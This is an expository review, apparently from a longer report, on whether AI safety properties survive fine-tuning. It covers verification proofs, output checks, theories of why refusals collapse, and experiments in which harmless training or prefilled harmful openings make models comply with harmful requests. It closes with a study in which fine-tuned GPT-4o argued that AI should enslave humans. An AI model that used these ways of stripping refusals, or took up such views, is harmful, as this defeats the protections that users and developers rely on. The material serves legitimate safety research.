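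They also give a formula for how far the last layer can change before the old splits may stop being enough. Write the property as CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y is the network's output and C lists the coefficients of the inequality. The old splits still settle the property if the change to the last layer has size at most

δ = s / (‖C‖ η).

Here s is the margin by which the existing proof clears the limit, and η is the greatest length of the activations entering the last layer. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. In the worked example with x₂ split in half, the margin is 0.5, ‖C‖ is 1, and the longest possible activations are (2, 0.5), with length 2.06, so the formula allows a change of 0.24 in any direction. The formula is conservative, since the weight on h₂ alone could safely rise by 0.5.

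| Method | Networks tested | Change to the weights | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference bounds, Paulsen and colleagues | 300 to 4,096 hidden neurons | 32-bit weights shortened to 16 bits | 745 of 842 properties proved, against at most 413 |
| Weight intervals, Wei and Liu | Four layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | Repeated small gradient steps | About 27 times as fast, or 94 times if only the last layer changed |
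| Transferred templates (FANC), Ugare and colleagues | Four architectures for small images | Quantisation to 16 or 8 bits; pruning of 10–90% | Median 1.55 times as fast for quantisation, 1.48 for pruning |
| Saved case splits (IVAN), Ugare and colleagues | 300 to 9,508 neurons | Quantisation to 16 or 8 bits | On average 2.4 times as fast for image networks, 3.8 for collision avoidance |

The speed-ups are not comparable because each is relative to a different verifier and set of properties. They also measure only how much faster it was to check a modified network, not how many of its properties still held.

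### When templates save work

Templates do not always save time, even when the weights stay fixed. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a template made for one verification query can settle others on the same network. Each query tested whether an image classifier's answer would stay the same after certain changes to one image, such as altering a few pixels. The study did not involve fine-tuning, so it provides no direct evidence on whether proofs survive training.

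Their explanation depends on stable neurons. A neuron is stable for a given range of inputs if the value entering its ReLU cannot change sign. In the worked example, h₁ is stable because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. But x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, so h₂ is unstable, and the verifier has to allow for both cases, which loosens the bounds. A template that covers many queries must include every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If each query has different unstable neurons, the template soon becomes too loose to prove anything.

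Das and colleagues measured this in twelve networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. The networks were trained by different methods on one of two standard sets of small images, MNIST or CIFAR-10. Templates usually matched more queries when more neurons were stable across those queries. They also did better on networks trained specifically to make robustness provable. Exceptions included some CIFAR-10 networks whose early layers had many stable neurons in common but few matches, because the ranges of activations still differed too much between queries.

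The time a template saves also depends on its layer. Suppose every layer takes equally long to check. A template at layer k of an L-layer network that matches a fraction ρ of queries then saves about ρ(L − k)/L of the total time, not counting the time spent making and searching templates. In a seven-layer network, an 80% match rate at layer 2 saves 57%, while a 95% match rate at layer 5 saves only 27% because five of the seven layers have already been checked.

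Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample queries for each image and then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. They tested it on a separate set of networks with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons, using 750,000 queries per network. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method that always used layers 2 and 3, and at best 2.1 times as fast as using no templates. For CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, however, the match rate was 0.0%, and the earlier method only wasted time. Large language models have not had the special training that made templates useful here, so the low match rates are discouraging for using templates on them.

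### The gap to language models

The largest fully connected network in the ReluDiff tests has about 4 million weights, and gpt-oss-120b has roughly 30,000 times as many. On the smaller network, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties within 30 minutes each when every pixel could vary by three shades of grey. The tools also handle simpler architectures than language models use. A language model's attention module multiplies activations by one another, so the remaining formula is not linear even when every ReLU is known to be on or off.

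The formula for last-layer changes also shows how small the permitted change can be in a large model. If a final layer receives 2,880 numbers, as in gpt-oss-120b, each of size about 1, the length of that input vector is about 54, compared with 2.06 in the worked example. With the same proof margin of 0.5, the permitted change for all the changed weights in the layer combined falls from 0.24 to about 0.009. Real activations and margins would be different, but a fixed margin always permits a smaller change as activations get longer.

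Faster computers would not provide the missing specification described earlier. For an image classifier, the property can be as simple as "the score for 7 is higher than every other score", which is a set of inequalities that a verifier can check against its bounds, but nobody has written such inequalities for harmlessness.

A developer could train a second network to score how harmful a model's answers are, then try to prove that the score always stays below 0.5. But the proof would cover only the score, so it would still hold if the second network wrongly gave a harmful answer a low score. If the model were small enough, a developer might still prove narrower properties, such as that a particular word never appears.

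The recent certificates for language models described earlier do not help with fine-tuning, because they apply only while the model stays the same. Das and colleagues review earlier work on reusing proofs and describe incremental versions of several kinds of verifier, but they mention none for language models.

A certificate that covered fine-tuning would need a limit on the size of the weight change, as in the interval and last-layer methods. A limit on the number of trained weights would not be enough, because a small LoRA adapter can make an arbitrarily large change to a matrix. Someone would also have to check that the finished fine-tune stayed within the limit, which anyone with both sets of weights can easily do by subtracting one from the other.

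### Checks outside the weights

Some guarantees can avoid the problem altogether because ordinary software enforces them on whatever the model produces. Grammar-constrained decoding is a common way to do this for output format. At each step a separate program keeps track of the text so far and works out which next tokens could still lead to a valid result. It sets the model's probability for all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

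P′(t) = P(t) / (total probability of the allowed tokens).

The program adds a token only if the resulting text can still be completed to fit the grammar, and it lets the model stop only when the text is complete. Every finished output therefore fits the grammar. This proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds equally for the original model, a fine-tuned model or one with random weights.

Suppose the clinic uses this method for a field called "urgency", whose value must be "low", "medium" or "high". The figures below are invented, and for simplicity each value is a single token.

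| Next token | Original, before masking | Original, after masking | Fine-tuned, before masking | Fine-tuned, after masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| medium | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| low | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both models always produce a valid value, but the most likely value changed from "high" to "low" after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave 90% of its probability to text outside the format, an obvious sign of trouble that the mask hides by returning a correctly formatted answer. Anyone who uses constrained decoding on a modified model would benefit from recording how much probability the mask removes.

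The guarantee covers only finished outputs, so a model that keeps adding spaces or never closes a quotation can hit the length limit and leave a broken record. The program must also know the model's vocabulary, which some people extend during fine-tuning. If the grammar allows only a completed medical record, the model cannot decline a request in an ordinary sentence, so a developer who wants to allow refusals has to include a place for them in the format.

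A validator, like the clinic's format check described earlier, examines the finished answer instead. It can also reject an answer for its content, for example if it gives a negative dose. When an answer fails, the program could ask the model for another. If a fine-tuned model fails the check a third of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of getting at least one valid answer in three attempts is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. Retrying makes valid answers more common without making them more accurate.

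For instance, the record {"penicillin_allergy": false} is valid JSON and passes a check for a true-or-false value, but it is dangerously wrong if the patient is allergic. The clinic's program can catch this error only if it compares the record with a trusted allergy list. A validator's guarantees therefore depend on the information available to it, and fine-tuning the model doesn't change that information.

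In reinforcement learning, the corresponding check is called a shield. It intercepts each action before it takes effect and blocks any action after which an unsafe outcome could become unavoidable. Take a vehicle that can change its speed by at most one cell per step and must stop before a wall. If it moves u cells now and then brakes as hard as it can, it needs

u + (u − 1) + … + 1 = u(u + 1)/2

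free cells in total. With nine cells left and a current speed of three, the vehicle could speed up to four without hitting the wall on this step. But it would then need ten cells to stop, so the shield refuses. A speed of three needs only six cells, so the shield allows it.

Retraining the vehicle's controller does not weaken this guarantee, because the shield's calculation never uses the controller's weights. But the calculation does use a model of the vehicle, so if the brakes wear out and take two steps to reduce the speed by one, the shield may permit an action that leads to a crash. Similarly, a permission check can stop a language model that calls other programs from sending email outside the clinic, whatever the model's weights are, provided every message goes through the check. But the check cannot detect bad advice in a message to a permitted colleague.

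For properties like harmlessness, developers often use a second learned model to screen the first model's answers. Ordinary software can ensure that every answer is screened, but the screening model still makes mistakes. Its measured error rate may also be out of date after the first model is fine-tuned, since the fine-tuned model can produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the original test.

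## Why further training moves behaviour it was not aimed at

Outside checks cover only a few of the claims in a model card. Whether the others still hold after further training depends on how that training changes the weights. A simple geometric argument suggests that training on an unrelated task should hardly weaken these claims.

### The random-update argument

A model with n weights can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and fine-tuning moves that point. Suppose that refusals change only if the point moves in d particular directions, and that training on the clinic's notes is unrelated to those directions, so its movement is effectively random. By symmetry, each of the n perpendicular directions then accounts for 1/n of the movement's squared length on average, so the d sensitive directions account for d/n. With 100 sensitive directions in a model of a billion weights, that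 share is one ten-millionth. Taking the square root gives the distance moved in the sensitive directions, which is about 0.03% of the total distance.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a formal version of this argument and then try to explain why it fails in practice. They attribute the failure to two of its assumptions. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the training loss, so its direction is not random. The geometry also changes during training, so a path that starts safe can turn towards the sensitive directions.

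### Measuring lost behaviour

Their reply starts with a measure of how much of a behaviour a model has lost. They describe a behaviour by a set of prompts and the ideal probabilities of the possible answers, and they assume that the original model matches these probabilities exactly. The loss is then the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

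Here p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the fine-tuned model's, and the result is averaged over the prompts. Suppose the original model refuses a request with probability 0.99, the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 0.60, and the only alternative is to comply. The divergence is then 0.99 log(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.40), or about 0.46, compared with zero if the probabilities had not changed.

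For a small change Δθ in the weights, the divergence is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the answer probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The formula has no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum when Δθ is zero. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in one of them. If the weights move a distance a₁ in a direction with eigenvalue λ₁, a₂ in a direction with eigenvalue λ₂, and so on, the loss is

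½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …).

A long move in directions with zero eigenvalues therefore costs almost nothing, while a short move in a sensitive direction can be expensive.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues then state three properties that together make up what they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** d of the eigenvalues are at least λ, and all the others add up to almost nothing.
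- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning step has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Let w be a weight that improves the clinic's summaries and s a weight that makes refusals less likely, with both starting at 0. Suppose that the fine-tuning loss near the start is

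L = −w − 0.1ws,

and that the loss of refusal behaviour is 4s². At the start, changing s has no effect on L because w is 0, so the first step changes only w. Once w has grown, raising s also lowers L, so training begins to raise s as well. After training for a time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), w is about t and s is about 0.05t². The damage is 4s², or 0.01t⁴. At t = 1 it is 0.01, and at t = 2 it is 0.16, which is 16 times as much.

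The general result has the same form. Under the three properties, the drift into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t² and the damage at least in proportion to t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound on damage by 16. If the first step had already overlapped with the sensitive directions, the drift would grow as t and the damage as t², so doubling the time would multiply the damage by only four. Because t⁴ is much smaller than t² when t is small, curvature coupling predicts that damage starts slowly and then rises steeply, which could look like a sudden failure.

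### Limits of the proof and its tests

The result holds only if the coupling is present. If the loss in the example had no ws term, s would never move, however long the training lasted. Springer and colleagues say that safety is inevitably lost when their condition holds, but they did not measure the coupling in any language model because they thought it would take too much computation.

The theorem is also local: it covers training times only up to some limit t₀, and it does not specify how many training steps that allows. A version that lets the sensitive directions rotate subtracts another term that grows as t², so it works only if the coupling outweighs the rotation.

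The proof also has a problem at very short times. The quadratic formula for the damage is an approximation whose error can grow as t³, and the proof subtracts this error from the t⁴ term. At t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times as large as t⁴. Unless the error is much smaller than the proof allows, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its damage is exactly 4s², but the published proof does not show that, in general, damage grows as t⁴ from the start of training.

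The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was guaranteed, but the sharp fall among those 100 is informative. They also calculated an overlap score by putting the actual weight change from fine-tuning into the quadratic formula. For full fine-tuning, where all the weights can change, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, but it missed a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety. With LoRA, the score did not reliably predict harm.

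Fine-tuning did not always increase harmfulness either. On a scale from 1 to 5, LLaMA-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 before fine-tuning. It scored 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries, 1.31 after general instructions and 1.10 after school mathematics. Two of these three scores are essentially unchanged, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Full fine-tuning on the same datasets raised the score to between 1.38 and 1.77.

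No experiment in the main text or appendix tracks damage over training time, so the predicted fourth-power relationship remains untested. The theory shows how harmless training could affect refusals after a harmless first step, but not that this usually happens.

### Safety training that affects only the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed by making such openings likely while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged.

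To test this, the researchers gave 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set to base models, which had not had safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

They also compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

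Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely affects what it would write after one.

Fine-tuning can also have the most effect on the opening tokens. The training loss is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, and tokens with low probability under the model tend to produce larger gradients. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The losses, gradients and changes in output probabilities were largest at the first few tokens, where the original model would usually have begun a refusal. After six gradient steps, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to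 87.9%.

That training data directly taught the model to comply with harmful requests, whereas the clinic's notes contain no such requests. But every example answer from the clinic starts straight away with a summary, so the model could learn to start all its answers directly, which would make refusals rarer. The experiment with harmful data does not test whether that happens. Penalising changes to the opening tokens did make safety last longer under fine-tuning attacks, which gives the explanation some support.

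How shallow the effect is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged order of training with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The staged order suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly throughout the answer. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Shallow safety training is therefore a common result of current methods, which often teach formulaic refusals, rather than an unavoidable property of language models.

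### Disrupted routing from harm to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, explain the loss of refusals by layer instead of by token. On their account, a fine-tuned model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests, but its last layers no longer turn that difference into a refusal. They call this step routing.

Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, after which it gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI. They then fine-tuned it on 100 general-purpose examples, and it gave harmful answers to 59.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. To find out what had changed, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations after each layer, converting them into scores for possible next tokens. At each layer, they subtracted the highest score for a compliant opening from the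 highest score for a refusal.

Before fine-tuning on the 100 examples, the refusal score was higher than the compliance score by the last layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. This suggests that fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it.

To test causation, Guo and colleagues copied the activations after one layer of the refusing model into the fine-tuned model and measured how much of refusal's original lead returned. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. A high figure is expected there, because almost no computation remains after the last layer and copying its activations nearly amounts to copying the output. The smaller effects at earlier layers are better evidence, since copying the refusing model's activations into the middle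 of the network did not fix the output. But the researchers copied activations at only one token position, so later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's own activations at other positions.

They also measured the Fisher matrix and, like Springer and colleagues, found sensitivity concentrated in a few directions. For refusals in the baseline model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. However, safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers, so refusals became less sensitive to small weight changes. This fits poorly with the claim that safety depends on sharp curvature. After the 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

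Guo and colleagues interpret this rise as damage to the routing, but it could also occur because the model refuses less often. They estimated sensitivity from the gradients of refusal answers, which are small when the model already gives those answers a high probability. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, with probability p of refusing, the squared gradient with respect to the score for refusal is (1 − p)², which is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. Estimated sensitivity therefore falls as a model learns to refuse and rises as it stops refusing. This does not explain why sensitivity rose only in the last layers and fell further in the middle layers.

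After the fine-tuning on 100 examples, training on ten safety examples was enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase, without any further training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its safety-related information. But a refusal phrase had almost the same effect on the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, which had no safety training. The recovery after ten examples is stronger evidence, but it needs to be compared with how quickly a base model learns to refuse from the same examples.

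If the routing account is right, fine-tuning should also affect refusals much more than general ability. In the Qwen2.5-7B model with the same safety training, harmful answers rose from 0% to 67.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%. The Llama model's accuracy fell further, from 63.1% to 47.2%. Since guessing would give 25%, it lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. General damage could therefore explain part of the drop in its refusals.

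Two other studies make it more plausible that information about harm survives. In experiments with artificial data, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training makes small changes to the weights that steer unsafe inputs into a matrix's null space, the set of inputs that the matrix maps to zero. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The activations at those tokens separated harmful responses from harmless ones, more clearly as the response got longer, so harm can still be detected from the activations when a model is far into a harmful answer.

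Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few examples cause the damage. Earlier researchers had traced safety loss to harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. For a Llama model trained on 256 safety examples, further training on the 100 general examples that least resembled harmful ones still raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 54.2%, while a random 100 raised it to 83.0%. With another selection method and the more heavily safety-trained Llama model, the examples selected as safer did slightly worse than random ones. Low initial overlap evidently gives limited protection, as curvature coupling would predict, although the selected examples may still have overlapped somewhat from the first step.

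### Searches for a safety region

If refusals had a fixed place in the weights, the clinic could freeze that part and train the rest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, provide the best-known evidence for such a place. One of their methods gives each weight the score

|weight × gradient of the loss|,

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. They calculated the scores once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then selected weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

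In the chat versions of Llama 2, this identified a region containing about 3% of the weights. Setting those weights to zero raised the rate of successful attacks from 0% to over 90%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of those answers may have been harmless.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the region helped only against minor fine-tuning. They suggest that further training can create new pathways around the original mechanism. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals by changing other parts of the network, even when the original model needs the frozen region to refuse.

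This result also weakens the random-update argument. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is about 200 million. If each of those weights counts as a sensitive direction, 3% of a random update's squared length falls in sensitive directions, 300,000 times the share in the earlier example. The number of sensitive directions could still be small, since one direction can involve many weights, but the 3% figure does not show that it is.

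A fixed region should also be the same whichever harmful requests researchers use to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten datasets. They measured agreement by intersection over union:

overlap = (number of weights in all ten regions) / (number of weights in at least one region).

Scores range from 0 for regions with nothing in common to 1 for identical regions. The researchers then removed weights that also ranked high for ordinary tasks and repeated the calculation.

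| What the method selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without weights for ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

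Li and colleagues conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods cannot find it reliably. They could not reproduce the published results of another method, which looks for whole layers.

The measure is strict, however. Suppose that each of ten regions has 100 weights, of which 90 are common to all ten and 10 occur in that region only. Any two regions share 90% of their weights, but the overlap of all ten is 90/190, or 0.47. Regions with moderate scores can therefore still have a large share of their weights in common. Chance cannot explain these scores, at least for small regions, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have essentially nothing in common. The second column of scores shows that many of the shared weights are also important for ordinary tasks, so freezing them could interfere with the new training.

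Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference, each of which combines many weights. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in those directions. Compared with a random part of equal size, this part made the models trained on mathematics more useful and the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. The directions therefore do not appear to be specific to safety, since they would then have mattered mainly for the harmful training.

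To compare the main directions of two weight changes, Ponkshe and colleagues used a measure called mode subspace overlap. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the two subspaces, with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, then

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / (the smaller of k₁ and k₂).

The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected value is the larger of k₁ and k₂, divided by d. Two random planes in three-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 2/3, so a high value can mean little unless it is compared with this baseline.

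All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. In models that had gone through general alignment training, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful updates should have overlapped most with those from alignment training, since both change safety, though in opposite directions. The pattern held across five Llama and Qwen models, which makes it doubtful that a simple filter could remove harmful changes and keep useful ones.

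These comparisons concern the largest components of an update, but a behaviour can depend on a small one. Glass and colleagues, for example, eliminated most refusals by removing a single direction from weights that also serve other behaviours.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The explanations are partly compatible because curvature coupling is about the path of the weights during training, shallow safety training is about positions in an answer, and disrupted routing is about layers. Guo and colleagues themselves describe refusal as partly a shallow mechanism near the output. But the explanations predict different results in some experiments that researchers could run on small open models.

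Researchers could test curvature coupling by saving a model at many points early in harmless fine-tuning and measuring its KL divergence from the original on refusals. Growth as t⁴ would appear as a line with a slope of 4 on a log-log plot. A slope of 2 would suggest that the training had overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, so curvature would not be needed to explain the damage. If the theory is right, removing the sensitive component from every gradient step should also preserve refusals, provided that the researchers update the sensitive directions as they rotate.

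One way to test whether safety training is shallow is to give the same harmless fine-tuning to two versions of a model, one with ordinary safety training and one trained to refuse even after a harmful opening. If the opening tokens are the weak point, the second version should keep more of its safety. If both lose the same amount, the weakness is probably elsewhere. Letting the original model write the first few tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model write the rest is a weaker test. It would probably restore refusals whatever the cause, because starting an answer with a refusal makes even base models refuse.

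To test the disrupted-routing account, researchers could train a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from the original model's middle-layer activations, then apply it to the fine-tuned model. If its accuracy fell along with the refusal rate, the information about harm would have been damaged or moved, contrary to the routing account. If it stayed accurate while refusals disappeared, researchers could restore the original weights in only the last few layers. If the routing account is right, refusals should return, and restoring the same number of middle layers should do much less. Unlike copying activations at the last layer, restoring weights would leave the model to compute its own output.

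## Experiments on fine-tuning

Researchers can measure whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals without knowing why it would. They usually test a model's behaviour, fine-tune the model on selected data, and repeat the test with the same prompts and grader. They then compare the result with a control, which is a copy of the model trained the same way on different data.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the test prompts, and to 20% after training on program code with security flaws. Training on any code might have had this effect. If a copy trained on sound code gives harmful answers to 5%, the flaws account for

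(20 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 15 percentage points.

Some papers report only the difference between the two trained copies, because the starting rate cancels out. This isolates the effect of the flaws but leaves out the 3 points that came with the harmless training. A developer who had trained on sound code would want to know about those 3 points.

Because the researchers choose the data and keep the other settings fixed, they can attribute differences in the models' behaviour to the data. They can't do this with a model found on the internet, because its maker may have changed several things at once. But their findings apply only to the models, data and training settings in the experiment. They also need to train more than one copy on each dataset, since two runs on the same data can give different results.

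### Harmless training data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later work on fine-tuning with harmless data. The researchers used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat with the officially recommended settings. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of instructions about images. They trained each model on its data once, then gave it 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

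| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the Llama model gave 53 such answers out of 330, up from 1. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after each fine-tuning, so a change of prompt cannot explain the increases. But the experiment had no control dataset, so it does not show which property of the instructions caused them.

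Newer models have not withstood fine-tuning better. Guo and colleagues, whose results for models with extra safety training appear above, also fine-tuned the ordinary released versions of two models on Alpaca. They counted any unsafe answer to a HEx-PHI request, which is a broader criterion than a score of 5, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
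| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Safety sometimes survives fine-tuning. After LoRA training on 100 examples, both models gave slightly fewer harmful answers than before, and Qwen had hardly changed even after 5,000. Springer and colleagues trained a small Llama model with LoRA on dialogue summaries and school mathematics, and its harmfulness score also barely changed.

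Guo and colleagues used aggressive settings when training all the weights. They went through the 100 examples five times, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues used in their main experiment. The 2023 experiments had already shown that higher learning rates and smaller batches tend to make safety worse. The Llama model's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than guessing. A developer would probably discard that last model for its low accuracy alone. With LoRA, accuracy was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples. Some of the safety gap between the two methods may therefore come from general damage to the model, and the methods also differed in learning rate and batch size.

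People can also fine-tune a model specifically to remove its refusals, which takes little data or money.

### Self-written answers and repeated runs

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine chance choices such as the order of the examples. They measured the share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that each model fulfilled. This share rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. All the runs used LoRA, so training only an adapter is not enough to preserve refusals. Each training set was almost three times as large as the larger one in Guo and colleagues' experiment, where LoRA's protection was already weaker.

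As a control, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself, then trained the model on those. This made the model much less harmful than training on the original answers did. On Dolly, it was safer than the untouched model after one pass through the data, though slightly less safe by the end. Fraser and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from new content and little from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

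There is a mathematical reason to be careful with this conclusion. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, then

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. When a model trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, its average gradient at the start is therefore zero, and the weights barely move. The control removed the new content, but it probably also removed most of the movement. It cannot separate damage caused by what the answers taught from damage that any equally large change to the weights would have done.

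The same formula is relevant to choosing between supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning weights the model's own answers by their rewards, so the average gradient is usually not zero. But training mainly shifts probability among answers the model already gives, so it might have fewer side effects than imitating someone else's answers. Fraser and colleagues' control does not test this because it had no reward. A fair comparison would use the same prompts for both methods and stop each at the same performance on the new task, since a method that teaches the model less will probably also have fewer side effects.

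The repeated runs also show that a single result can be misleading. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the 440 unsafe requests across five seeds. This range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly four points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of five to six points by chance alone. Averaging five runs on each side would reduce this to about 2.5 points. The spread was the largest in the experiment, but a researcher who trains only one model with a protective method and one without it can't tell whether their own results vary as much.

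The same fine-tuned model can give different results when tested twice. When prompted to write something cruel about Asian students, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly produced a rebuke on one attempt and racist abuse on another. Repeated scores also varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. A response scored as "fulfilled" is not always harmful. The evaluator counted a request for political insults as fulfilled when the Llama model's response was a mild remark about the economy.

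GPT-4o-mini instead became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. A safety evaluation appeared in the training log, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added protections to the service. Without access to the weights, they could not tell whether the model itself still produced the refusals or whether they came from another part of the service.

### Emergent misalignment

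All these experiments test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model respond badly to innocent ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that the researchers first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw with no warning about it. They asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it argued that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave plainly dangerous advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

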